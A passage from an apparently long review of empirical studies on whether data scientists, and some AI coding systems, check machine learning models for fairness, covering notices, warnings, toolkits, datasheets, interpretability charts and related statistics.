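Early column choices could persist even when people learned about the protected columns in time to remove them. Of the 17 people who got notices at the end, 11 still used race or gender, almost as many as in the arm with no notices. One admitted they hadn't fully taken the notices into account because "they only popped up at the end". According to the activity logs, this group reworked its code most heavily in the last fifth of the task, so people were still working when the notices arrived. Many of those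 who got notices throughout worked hardest in the first fifth, when they were still exploring the data and choosing columns.

Tiredness could explain some of this, since people near the end of a two-hour task for a fixed fee may want to finish, whatever they think of their earlier choices. Harrison and colleagues accept that a good team at a company might catch the problem later in review, but they point out that not every organisation has solid procedures for auditing models, and that some decisions are visible only to the person writing the code.

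### How the finished models treated racial groups

Judged on all applicants together, the three arms produced similar models. The average F1 score was 0.48 without notices, 0.52 with notices throughout and 0.45 with notices at the end. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Harrison and colleagues compared racial groups by calculating F1 for each and subtracting the lowest score from the highest. This range averaged 0.33 for models built without notices, 0.19 with notices throughout and 0.23 with notices at the end. The overall scores did not show this difference between the models.

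The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The median range in F1 fell from 0.31 without notices to 0.22 with notices throughout, a smaller drop than in the average range. The average range in false positive rates was 0.16 in both arms. Recall and the false negative rate should always add up to 1, but in the published overall scores they average 0.65 and 0.47 for the models built without notices, so small differences between the arms on those scores shouldn't be given much weight.

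F1 is also an awkward way to compare groups whose approval rates are so different. A model that approved half of the people the lender had approved and 20% of the people it had refused, whatever their race, would satisfy equalized odds. But with the approval rates in this dataset, its F1 would be 0.35 for Black applicants and 0.61 for white applicants, a range of 0.26. The lender had approved so few Black applicants that most of those the model approved would be people the lender had refused. So some of the 0.33 probably comes from the data rather than from how the models treated people. This doesn't explain the difference between the arms, since everyone had the same data.

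A worse problem is that the range can be zero even when approval rates differ widely. A model that copied the lender perfectly would have an F1 of 1 for every group, and so a range of zero, but it would still approve 13% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. Harrison and colleagues don't report how many people of each race the participants' models approved, so the notices may have evened out the errors without getting many more Black applicants a loan.

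### Would they put the model to use?

In the final survey, 47% of the people who saw no notices said they would not be comfortable with their model making real loan decisions, compared with 65% of those who saw notices throughout and 76% of those who saw them at the end. Nearly half of the people who saw no notices thought their model was the best anyone could achieve with the data, compared with less than a quarter in each of the other groups.

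Their reasons differed more than the percentages did. People without notices who had doubts mostly wanted higher accuracy or more time to try other techniques. Only two of the 17 said that fairness concerns outweighed the benefits of using the model, compared with eight people who had notices throughout and five who had them at the end. Yet people in all three arms were about equally likely to agree that their model was biased. Those without notices apparently suspected bias in a general way, at least once asked, but had no specific finding that would make it a reason to hold the model back.

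Participants in every arm mostly explained their choice of model in terms of "accuracy", but Harrison and colleagues warn that it often wasn't clear which metric people meant. The researchers had asked for the best model rather than the most accurate one, and they suggest that participants may have said "accuracy" because it sounded more objective. Some people may therefore have used the word loosely to mean "good", but the researchers say they lack the data to settle this.

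They also warn against generalizing from counts out of 17 to data scientists as a whole. They ran no statistical comparisons between the arms because the groups were too small to detect most differences, but they write that people with notices throughout were "significantly" less likely to use protected columns. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives some support for that. If the notices made no difference, a gap as large as 12 against 5 would turn up about 4% of the time. A gap as large as the 15 against 11 for deleting incomplete rows would turn up about 22% of the time, so it could easily be chance.

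### Ten minutes with mortgage data

Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, studied people with much less expertise. They recruited 48 people in the United States with at least some college education, and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions. That left 17 in each of two arms. (The limitations section mentions a five-minute task, but the description of the method gives a limit of ten minutes.)

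Participants trained models without writing code, using a web page modelled on commercial tools that build models automatically. The page listed columns from 10,000 US mortgage records, including income, loan amount, race, gender and ethnicity. Participants ticked the columns they wanted, picked one of three algorithms and clicked a button to train the model. The control arm then saw accuracy, F1 and some example predictions. The other arm also got a warning about possible bias when they ticked a sensitive column and, after training, a chart of the true positive rate for each group, but they could ignore both.

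Li and Toxtli-Hernández gave much narrower instructions than the Retrograde study did. They told every participant to build the best-performing model, meaning the one with the highest accuracy and F1, so anyone who ticked the box for race because it might raise the score was following the instructions.

The 17 people in the control arm used an average of 2.35 of the three sensitive columns, and at least nine of them used all three. People who saw the warning and chart used an average of 1.12. Li and Toxtli-Hernández also measured each model's equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in true positive rates between two groups. They measured it separately for race, gender and ethnicity and kept the largest of the three. This gap averaged 0.142 (about 14 percentage points) in the control arm and 0.047 (about 5 points) in the other. Both differences between the arms would be very unlikely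 to arise by chance, with p-values below 0.003. As in the Retrograde data, the outcome was the lender's decision, so a "deserving" applicant was one whom a lender had approved.

People may have gotten smaller gaps because they dropped the sensitive columns, or because they saw the chart and kept trying until the bars looked more even. The experiment had no arm with only the warning or only the chart, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show whether people compare groups unprompted, because the control version of the web page gave them no way to do it.

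Participants also rated how morally acceptable it would be to use their model for real loans, on a scale from 1 to 7. The control arm averaged 3.60, below the midpoint, and the arm with warnings averaged 3.05. Li and Toxtli-Hernández had predicted the opposite, that warnings would make people more confident in the ethics of their models, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.09). As in the study of Retrograde's notices, people who saw how their models treated different groups rated those models as less acceptable, even though the models were fairer on the researchers' measures.

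### When an AI system writes the code

Data scientists increasingly use AI systems to write this kind of code, and two teams have given such systems tasks that don't mention fairness. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write code that trains a prediction model for tasks such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending. Each request listed the available columns and let the language model choose which to use. On average, the code used any given sensitive column about 88% of the time.

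The researchers had also added some absurd columns, such as the applicant's favourite colour, to see whether the systems used every column. They did not; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89% of the sensitive columns but only 11% of the absurd ones. The generated code therefore selected columns by apparent relevance, much as the seven Retrograde participants did when they called race or gender a useful predictor. A general instruction to avoid biased code did not help.

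Bui and colleagues count every use of a sensitive column as bias, which is debatable. Their list includes age in a task about health insurance charges, where the case against using it is much weaker than the case against using race in lending. They also didn't train the models described in the code, so they can't say how those models would have treated anyone. But every program in the sample they checked by hand used the sensitive columns as ordinary predictors, and none used them to test or correct for unfairness.

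Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested two AI agents that build and refine models on their own. In the basic request, an imaginary dermatologist asked for a model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The data recorded each patient's skin tone. In seven runs, the agent AIDE never used that column or calculated a fairness metric. The other agent, MLZero, used skin tone as a predictor in about half of its runs and took no explicit steps to make the model fairer. Both teams tested language models from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may behave differently.

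Richter and colleagues then added "Be fair towards skin tone" to the request, but AIDE's code still didn't calculate any fairness metric. When they specified which gap between light and dark skin they wanted to keep small, three of AIDE's seven programs monitored fairness across skin tones and included steps to improve it. All seven did so once the researchers also suggested methods, but the resulting models were no fairer. For patients with the darkest skin, the models' performance was often close to chance.

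## Randomised trials of reminders, stories and incentives

Data scientists who never compare groups may lack the motivation, the knowledge, or a tool that makes it easy. Retrograde's notices and the students' toolkits supplied some of each at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Two trials come closer to separating their effects. Dong and colleagues gave experienced data scientists either a story about unfair lending or a fairness toolkit. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, varied the data, advice and rewards they gave to about 400 engineers.

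### A story or a toolkit

Dong and colleagues recruited 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience, without mentioning that the study was about fairness. Each built two models over Zoom, in sessions of about an hour that were at least a day apart. One model predicted credit risk from the German credit data, and the other predicted income from the census data, to advise a state government on who should get help with housing.

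In the first session, everyone worked in an ordinary notebook with no prompt. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned six people to see a short story at the top of their notebook and six to use the Aequitas toolkit. The story for the credit task described banks' long history of biased lending. It cited research in which 56% of women would have received an unfair offer compared with men who had worse credit profiles. So the story gave participants a reason to check for unfairness and also showed them which group to check.

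The researchers scored every session against a checklist of 12 practices they considered responsible. For some of these practices, the table shows how many people out of six followed each one.

| Practice | Story group, first session | Story group, after the story | Toolkit group, first session | Toolkit group, with Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at overall results | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Audited the model for bias | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
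| Explored subgroups in the data | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Compared several models | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Tuned settings | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Went back and revised earlier steps | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Average score out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |

After reading the story, four of the six people audited their model for bias without any new software, and the other two did no audit. The four evidently knew how to do it but hadn't thought of it as part of the job. One participant in the toolkit group said that normally "I only care about accuracy and F-1". With only six readers, the true share of experienced data scientists who would respond to such a story could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. All six toolkit users audited their model, which is less surprising because the researchers had asked them to use an auditing tool.

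The average scores overstate how specific the story's effect was to fairness. Only five of the 12 practices deal with fairness directly: exploring subgroups, auditing for bias, and three kinds of technique for reducing it. Together, the six story readers followed 17 more practices than in their first session, and six of those 17 dealt directly with fairness. In the toolkit group, 12 of about 27 additional practices did. Most of the rest were general good practices, such as trying several models, though some people used these general practices for the sake of fairness. One participant reported that adjusting a model's settings had made it less biased, "with a little sacrifice of model performance".

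Everyone did the plain session first, so practice may explain part of the rise. Someone who already knows how the session works has more time to compare models and tune settings. Practice is unlikely to explain the audits, because nothing in the first session gave anyone a reason to look for bias in the second. A third group with two plain sessions would have shown how much practice alone contributes.

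The researchers also devised the checklist themselves, and they report no independent check on the scoring. One item gives credit for handling missing values, even by removing them. By that standard, a participant in the Retrograde study could have earned the point by deleting incomplete rows, which made the loan data less fair.

### How fair the second models were

Dong and colleagues measured fairness with the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong:

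False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision

They divided the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Suppose a model flags people as bad credit risks, and 10% of the men it flags would have repaid. If the ratio is 2.05, then 20.5% of the women it flags would have repaid.

The ratio fell from 2.05 to 1.65 in the story group and from 2.45 to 1.18 in the toolkit group. The toolkit group's improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the story group's could easily be. The researchers report a p-value of 0.11 for the story group, which matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test gives about 0.21. They calculate that with six people they had only about a one in five chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The story may have made the models somewhat fairer, but this trial was too small to tell.

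The comparison between the two groups is more trustworthy than either group's change over time, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and both groups had practised once. Judging by the published averages and test statistics, the ratio fell further in the toolkit group than in the story group, by more than chance would easily produce (p is about 0.03). However, the toolkit group had an advantage, because Aequitas calculates the false discovery rate for each demographic group, so its users could see something close to the number the researchers would judge them on.

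A different metric might have led to a different result. In the loan example at the start, Model 1 had an equal opportunity gap of 40 points and Model 2 had none. If "will repay" is the positive prediction, their false discovery rate ratios are 2.3 and 2.0, which makes them look almost equally unfair. Dong and colleagues don't say which prediction they counted as positive. A false discovery is a good borrower whom the bank refuses if the positive prediction is "bad risk", but a loan that goes bad if it is "will repay".

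Accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.59 to 0.60 with the story and from 0.61 to 0.58 with the toolkit. The researchers take this as a sign that fairness need not reduce accuracy much, though they concede that they could have missed a real loss. It is also hard to learn how fairness affects accuracy from these models, because they did worse than a model that gives everyone the same prediction. In the German credit data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time. In the census data, predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time.

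### Willing, but short of time

Before the trial, Dong and colleagues predicted that both the story and the toolkit would work mainly through motivation, since people with this much experience already had the technical skills. Participants' ratings seem to support this prediction. On a scale from −2 to 2, everyone in both groups rated the effect on their motivation at the maximum. The scale had no neutral option, which may have pushed the ratings up.

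If the ratings are right, the story motivated people as much as the toolkit did, but the toolkit group's models improved much more. The story group therefore probably needed more than motivation. One participant said that without Aequitas, "I would feel reluctant to put so much effort" into checking fairness by hand. Using Aequitas also took effort, and the toolkit group's average effort rating, on a scale up to 7, rose from 1 in the first session to 2.83 in the second, while the story group's ratings barely changed.

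The story, which is about women borrowers, may also have less effect on a mostly male team. Three of its six readers were women, and all three said they could relate to the people banks had treated unfairly. All six toolkit users were men. Six readers are too few to show whether the story affects men and women differently.

The researchers turned off the notebook's AI assistants, which many data scientists would now use to write this kind of code. An assistant can write a subgroup check in seconds, so a reminder might have more effect when people have an assistant. But participants had no manager or competing priorities, so Dong and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what the story and the toolkit would do at work.

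### Four hundred engineers and a skewed sample

Cowgill and colleagues asked engineers to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the kind of information found on a job application. About 80% of the engineers attended a university machine learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience. The bootcamp participants had less experience, but 31% of them had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

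The data came from an international survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each engineer applied their program to the same 20,000 people, whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers randomly assigned engineers to four arms:

- Control: a skewed sample of data for training the program, with no warning.
- Better data: a representative sample.
- Reminder: the skewed sample, plus a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
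- Reminder and guidance: the skewed sample, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's advance registration, describes the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience" that fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. If a company has test scores mostly for men who did well and women who did badly, a program trained on them will predict scores that are too low for women in general, even if every recorded score is correct.

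Within each arm, the researchers also randomly varied the accuracy threshold students had to reach to pass the homework and the extra credit they earned for a given improvement. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. Rewards for both students and freelancers depended on accuracy on the representative group of 20,000, so an engineer stood to gain by correcting for the skewed sample. In the Retrograde study, by contrast, a model could score well by copying the lender's disparities.

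Cowgill and colleagues conclude that skewed training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and that engineers with representative data produced less biased programs. They attribute a third of that benefit to the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with better data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the rewards, which the researchers explain by arguing that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020) reports on a talk in which Cowgill blamed the data more than the programmers, but said that both contributed because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another.

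So employers may achieve little by rewarding accuracy if the data are skewed. An engineer can work hard to fit a skewed sample without making the program any better for people outside it.

Apart from that one third, the four-page summary by Cowgill and colleagues gives no effect sizes and refers readers to a longer manuscript. It shows which approaches worked better, but a manager couldn't use it to judge whether a reminder is worth the trouble. The study hasn't appeared in a journal since, and Cowgill's CV from May lists it only as a 2020 conference paper (Cowgill, 2026).

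### More accurate, but about as biased

The reminder made the engineers' programs more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Here, bias means that predictions are too high or too low on average, and variance means that they are scattered. Suppose three women would each score 250 on the maths test, and a program predicts 210, 230 and 250. The average prediction is 230, so the bias is −20. A common measure of total error, the mean squared error, combines the two:

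Mean squared error = bias² + variance = 400 + 267 = 667

Another program predicts 220, 230 and 240. Its mean squared error is 400 + 67 = 467, so it is more accurate, but it still underrates these women by 20 points on average. The reminder's effect is therefore another reason to doubt the students who took higher accuracy as a sign of fairness.

Cowgill and colleagues don't explain in the summary why a warning about bias would mostly reduce scatter. Perhaps it made people more careful in general. When they registered the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua suggested that ordinary cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) could do much to reduce bias even without special methods. Dong and colleagues' participants also compared more models and tuned more settings after reading the story, which fits this explanation.

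The guidance covered standard remedies for a skewed sample, such as giving more weight in training to the kinds of people the sample mostly left out, or creating artificial records that resemble the rare ones. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs turned out worse than those of people who got only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had foreseen that programmers might misunderstand such techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

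The success of the engineers who understood the guidance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers randomised only who received the paper. The engineers who understood it were probably already better at the task and might have written less biased programs anyway.

A reminder's wording may matter too. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz presented business decision-makers with different arguments about fairness. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. Engineers building a system may react differently from these managers, who were deciding whether to use one.

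### Who wrote the program

Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether some engineers write less biased programs than others. They found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or people who showed little implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. The trial had little chance of detecting a difference for some groups. For example, only about 5% of the engineers, around 20 people across all four arms, were Black or Latino.

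The engineers' errors did follow a pattern, however. Two men's programs were more likely to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. If two programs' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, then:

Variance of the averaged errors = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and does nothing when they are identical (ρ = 1). It can't remove a bias that both programs share. If each underrates women by 20 points, so does their average. A mixed team could therefore make more accurate predictions without being fairer to women. The result is easy to misread as showing that men write more biased programs. VentureBeat had to correct its headline and article after misinterpreting the study.

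### From looking to fixing

The two trials seem to disagree about reminders because they measured different things. Dong and colleagues looked at whether people checked for bias, and most did after the story. Cowgill and colleagues looked at bias in the programs' predictions, and their reminder did little to reduce it. A prompt changes what people check more reliably than it changes what their programs predict. Even in the story group, four people audited their model, only three went back to revise earlier steps, and the improvement in fairness could be due to chance.

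Someone who finds a gap between groups still has to work out what causes it, choose a remedy and apply it correctly. Aequitas helped with some of this by showing people the gap again after each change. One participant called it a "forcing function" for revisiting the model, and all six toolkit users went back and revised earlier steps.

An engineer who checks for bias may still miss it if the sample is skewed. Suppose women average 230 in the training data but 250 in the population. A program that predicts 230 for the average woman will look right in any subgroup check on the engineer's own data, because the test cases come from the same skewed sample. The 20-point error appears only when the program is used on the wider population. Even a motivated engineer with a good toolkit would miss it unless they found out how the sample had been collected or got better data.

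## Practitioners thinking aloud before and after they meet a toolkit

The trials measured what people did after a prompt or with a toolkit, but showed little of how they reasoned. In think-aloud studies, participants talk while they work, so researchers can hear whether fairness comes up, what people mean by it and when they stop checking. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare how people reasoned before and after a toolkit tutorial.

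### A hospital wants a model

The researchers interviewed 30 people who build, deploy or evaluate models in fields such as healthcare and finance. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. The ten newcomers first worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They then had a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and did a similar task, predicting whether people would make high or low use of medical services. The other 20 did only the first task, with a toolkit they already knew.

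The brief for the hospital task was about costs and services. But the participants were unpaid, and most had volunteered to learn more about the harm algorithms can do, so they had more reason than most to think of fairness. The newcomers still did not readily think of it before the tutorial. Balayn and colleagues do not report how many raised it.

Some newcomers understood "bias" as a statistical skew unrelated to groups of people. One participant gave the example of a machine that adds its own noise to blood pressure readings. This is a legitimate use of the word, but a careful person who understands it this way can respond to a warning about bias by cleaning up measurements. That may partly explain why the engineers whom Cowgill and colleagues reminded about biased algorithms made their predictions less scattered but not much less biased.

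Other participants thought data quality settled whether a model was fair. One said they talked about data quality first, as the well-known machine learning teacher Andrew Ng recommends. This is sensible advice, but Balayn and colleagues found that it had led some people to overlook how a model's design can also create unfairness. Another participant couldn't see how the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, might harm anyone, "because it just influences accuracy", but was reluctant to rule out harm.

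Even some of the people with the most fairness experience relied on such rules of thumb. Balayn and colleagues mention, for example, the flawed belief that deleting rows with missing values always improves a model. In the Retrograde loan data, deleting such rows removed successful women.

Three of the ten newcomers evaluated their model on subgroups of patients, although they had never heard of equalized odds. All three had long experience building models. People with less modelling experience often skipped this step, even if they had some fairness training. Checking subgroups is also an ordinary way to find where a model goes wrong, so people who have seen models fail may do it out of habit.

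Long experience can't be enough, however, because none of the 12 data scientists in Dong and colleagues' trial checked for bias in their first session, though all had at least five years' experience. The hospital task also made checking easy, because the researchers provided ready-made code whenever a participant mentioned something they wanted to explore.

### Deleting the column

Deng and colleagues studied 11 practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Before the interview, each spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model from the records of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. The model was supposed to predict students' performance so that teachers could decide who needed extra tutoring. The researchers asked participants to think about fairness but had not yet shown them a toolkit.

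Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive column. Seven tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns, an approach called fairness through unawareness, and none of the seven considered whether other columns might be proxies. (The lists of participants behind these two counts don't quite match, so either could be off by one.) The records also covered the parents' jobs and education, so deleting the address because it can indicate social class would have left other indicators in place.

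In the Retrograde study, most people who got no notices used race or gender as a predictor. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that when people are thinking about fairness, many delete the sensitive column instead of using it and consider the problem solved.

Participants drew heavily on their own lives to decide what was sensitive. One, a former teacher, worried about the columns for the parents' jobs because knowing that a child's parents are well educated can sway a teacher. As with the students' educated guesses, these judgements depended heavily on who made them. Participants recognised this, and several wanted to talk to education or legal experts, one of them before doing any modelling.

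### After the tutorial

On their second task, the newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study began to discuss whether their model's outputs might be unfair. They weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and thought about how to reduce gaps. One said the tutorial had made them realise "it's not only about the dataset".

But six of the ten ran all the metrics the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant. They called a model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. Their verdict on the bank's Model 2, which has no equal opportunity gap but a disparate impact ratio of 0.75, would depend on which metric they picked.

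Four of the nine people with moderate fairness experience also took the toolkits at face value, as did two of the 11 with the most experience. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between six of ten and two of 11 would occur about 8% of the time. How people had learned about fairness seems to matter too. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without thinking about what they meant. All ten people who had discussed the subject more with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged their choices by the use case.

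It is hard to tell how much of the newcomers' progress was due to the toolkit. They all had the tutorial, so nobody did the second task after only talking to the interviewer. One newcomer, asked whether the toolkit had changed their perspective, gave more credit to the discussion as a whole. Another participant said the interviewer's mention of proxies had made them realise that protecting some columns doesn't completely remove bias.

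With more time, the newcomers might have become more critical. They never saw the warnings in Fairlearn's documentation, for example, though Balayn and colleagues note that practitioners don't always seem to heed them. The researchers saw no sign that toolkits affected how people thought about broader harms, such as whether a hospital should use a model for this purpose.

### Letting the example choose

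The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study had more experience of fairness problems than these newcomers, but most were no more reflective once they had the software. They spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, then applied one of them to their tutoring model. Most copied code from a tutorial or the documentation. Only one of the 11 tried to reason about what their choice of metric or sensitive column might imply, while the others in effect left that choice to whoever had written the example.

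The toolkits also influenced what people tried to predict. Seven participants had started with a model that predicts a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to predicting categories, such as whether a student needs help, after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. One also changed to the type of model used in Fairlearn's example notebook to make the example easier to follow.

Switching from predicted grades to a yes-or-no prediction can matter to students. A school that has predicted grades can tutor the student who is struggling most first and continue until the money runs out. A yes-or-no prediction requires someone to set a cut-off in advance, and it doesn't distinguish a student just above the cut-off from the best in the class. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the toolkit.

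Participants had limited time, but they said they would take the same shortcuts at work. In the researchers' survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness issue.

### A checkbox or a place to start

In Balayn and colleagues' study, 55% of the participants who were more experienced with fairness had concerns about toolkits, including that a toolkit can become a checkbox. One participant complained that fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies, which people sometimes tick without asking any questions. On this view, a toolkit reduces a broad question to the gaps that software can compute, and someone who gets an acceptable number stops thinking about patients whom the model might harm in other ways.

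Another participant argued that toolkits do the opposite. When practitioners see how many metrics and methods there are, they realise that fairness is difficult and that they can't follow the same five steps every time. On this view, a toolkit helps more by starting people thinking than by doing calculations.

The interviews contain examples of both effects. Which matters more depends on what people would have done without the toolkit. The newcomers had rarely discussed fairness, so a toolkit had little discussion to cut short, and even a badly chosen metric might have alerted them to a large gap.

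The checkbox argument is stronger for a team that would otherwise have consulted patients, doctors or lawyers. But Balayn and colleagues didn't follow any teams, so they can't show that toolkits replace that consultation. The Retrograde results are somewhat reassuring, since people who saw how their models treated different groups were less comfortable using them. However, those people had no employer waiting for a finished model, and the checkbox complaint was mainly about companies.

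Better software won't remove the problem entirely. One participant said using the toolkit hadn't changed their view, because they already believed in the techniques and trusted any toolkit that implemented them correctly. But a toolkit can correctly calculate a metric that is wrong for the job.

### Noticing problems in unfamiliar data

A datasheet may also prompt people to think about fairness. It describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 people a facial recognition project with several ethical problems. Most worked in industry, but eight were students. In the scenario, a chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect customers' faces, recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd chose the 171 training photos so that about 71% showed men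 and 89% showed white people. A system trained on such photos may work worse for women and for people who aren't white.

Boyd randomly assigned 11 people to get a datasheet along with the photos and 12 to get only the photos. They thought aloud for about 25 minutes, and then Boyd interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

| When people first mentioned an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
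|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised a problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. A difference this large would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Four of the seven first mentioned a problem while reading the datasheet, which suggests the datasheet helped. The one person who never mentioned a problem had not read it.

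However, Boyd had written in the datasheet that the photos were mostly of white people and men and that the people in them had not necessarily consented, so readers didn't have to discover those problems themselves. The datasheet also made little difference to how many people raised biased training data in particular. Five people with a datasheet and four without did so unprompted.

Asking participants about ethics worked well. By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 had named at least one ethical problem, so most of those who said nothing about ethics while working knew enough to identify one. Boyd suggests that teams ask about ethics occasionally rather than on every form, because people might get into the habit of answering "no".

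People who know about a kind of bias can still miss it in a dataset. One participant without a datasheet mentioned a well-known project about bias in facial recognition almost immediately. The participant then opened the photos and thought they were "almost uniformly distributed", though a count would have shown an imbalance between men and women.

Participants also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted the photos to reflect the shops' customers or location, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two considered darkening photos of light-skinned people. Only two said the aim should be similar accuracy for each group, which they would need a subgroup check to confirm.

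Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Race and policing were in the news, so participants may have noticed more than they would have at another time.

### Explanations in place of a fairness check

Data scientists without a fairness toolkit may still have an interpretability tool, which shows how a model uses each column of its data. One popular tool, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the columns and plots the results. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether such tools help data scientists spot problems. They watched 11 people at a large technology company use either SHAP or a type of model whose workings can be plotted directly, then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience.

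The researchers planted several faults in the census income data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One of the others noticed the spike and didn't know why it was there, but decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

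About half of the survey respondents saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but were about as likely to consider it ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness highly. Many relied on intuition or on the mere existence of the charts. No more than 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts represented.

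Some respondents in Kaur and colleagues' study used the charts to judge fairness, although the study was not designed to test it. One looked at the most important columns and concluded that ethnicity and gender bias had little effect on the model. Others expected the tools to check automatically for unfair outcomes, which no interpretability tool could do at the time.

A column's low importance doesn't rule out a large gap between groups, as is also true with FairML, the tool that two of the students used. Suppose a bank's model ignores gender and approves applicants based only on whether they work in certain occupations. If 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants work in those occupations, gender has zero importance, but the disparate impact ratio is 0.5.

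More experienced respondents were better at reading the charts and less willing to put the model to use. Experts were also more cautious in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study that observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists exploring data about Titanic passengers. The novices tended to let SHAP's charts guide them and risked relying on them too much, while the experts used the charts selectively to test their own hypotheses. But the novices did slightly better on questions about the model and data, with 81% correct compared with 74%, because they had studied the charts more thoroughly.

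### A model that fails only Black men

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested explanations of a model that was unfair by design. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which US lawyers have to pass, and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants were recruited through Prolific and were not data scientists, so their answers show how explanations can affect the public but are only indirect evidence about the people who build models.

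The model was right about 93.7% of the candidates in the researchers' data. That sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. Participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one of three displays:

- Baseline: the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model.
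- Model: the same, plus statistics about the model's accuracy.
- Everything: all of that, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

All the added information was correct, but none of it showed how the model treated different groups. The researchers call such material "trust junk". They deliberately left out the importance of each column, which would have revealed that the model relied on race and gender. For the similar candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

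People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw the baseline display. Only three participants came close to working out what the predictions depended on, and none got it completely right.

The effect on judgements of fairness is less certain. A larger share of people rated the model as fair with either of the fuller displays than with the baseline. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for fairness across races was 3.9 with the baseline display and 4.8 with each of the others. Differences this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. But the researchers asked four questions about fairness and ethics, and on the other three (gender, bias in general and ethics in general) the differences could easily be due to chance. With four questions, the probability of getting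 at least one result this strong by chance could be as high as 14%.

In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the baseline display mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. People who had less to look at may have paid more attention to who was failing.

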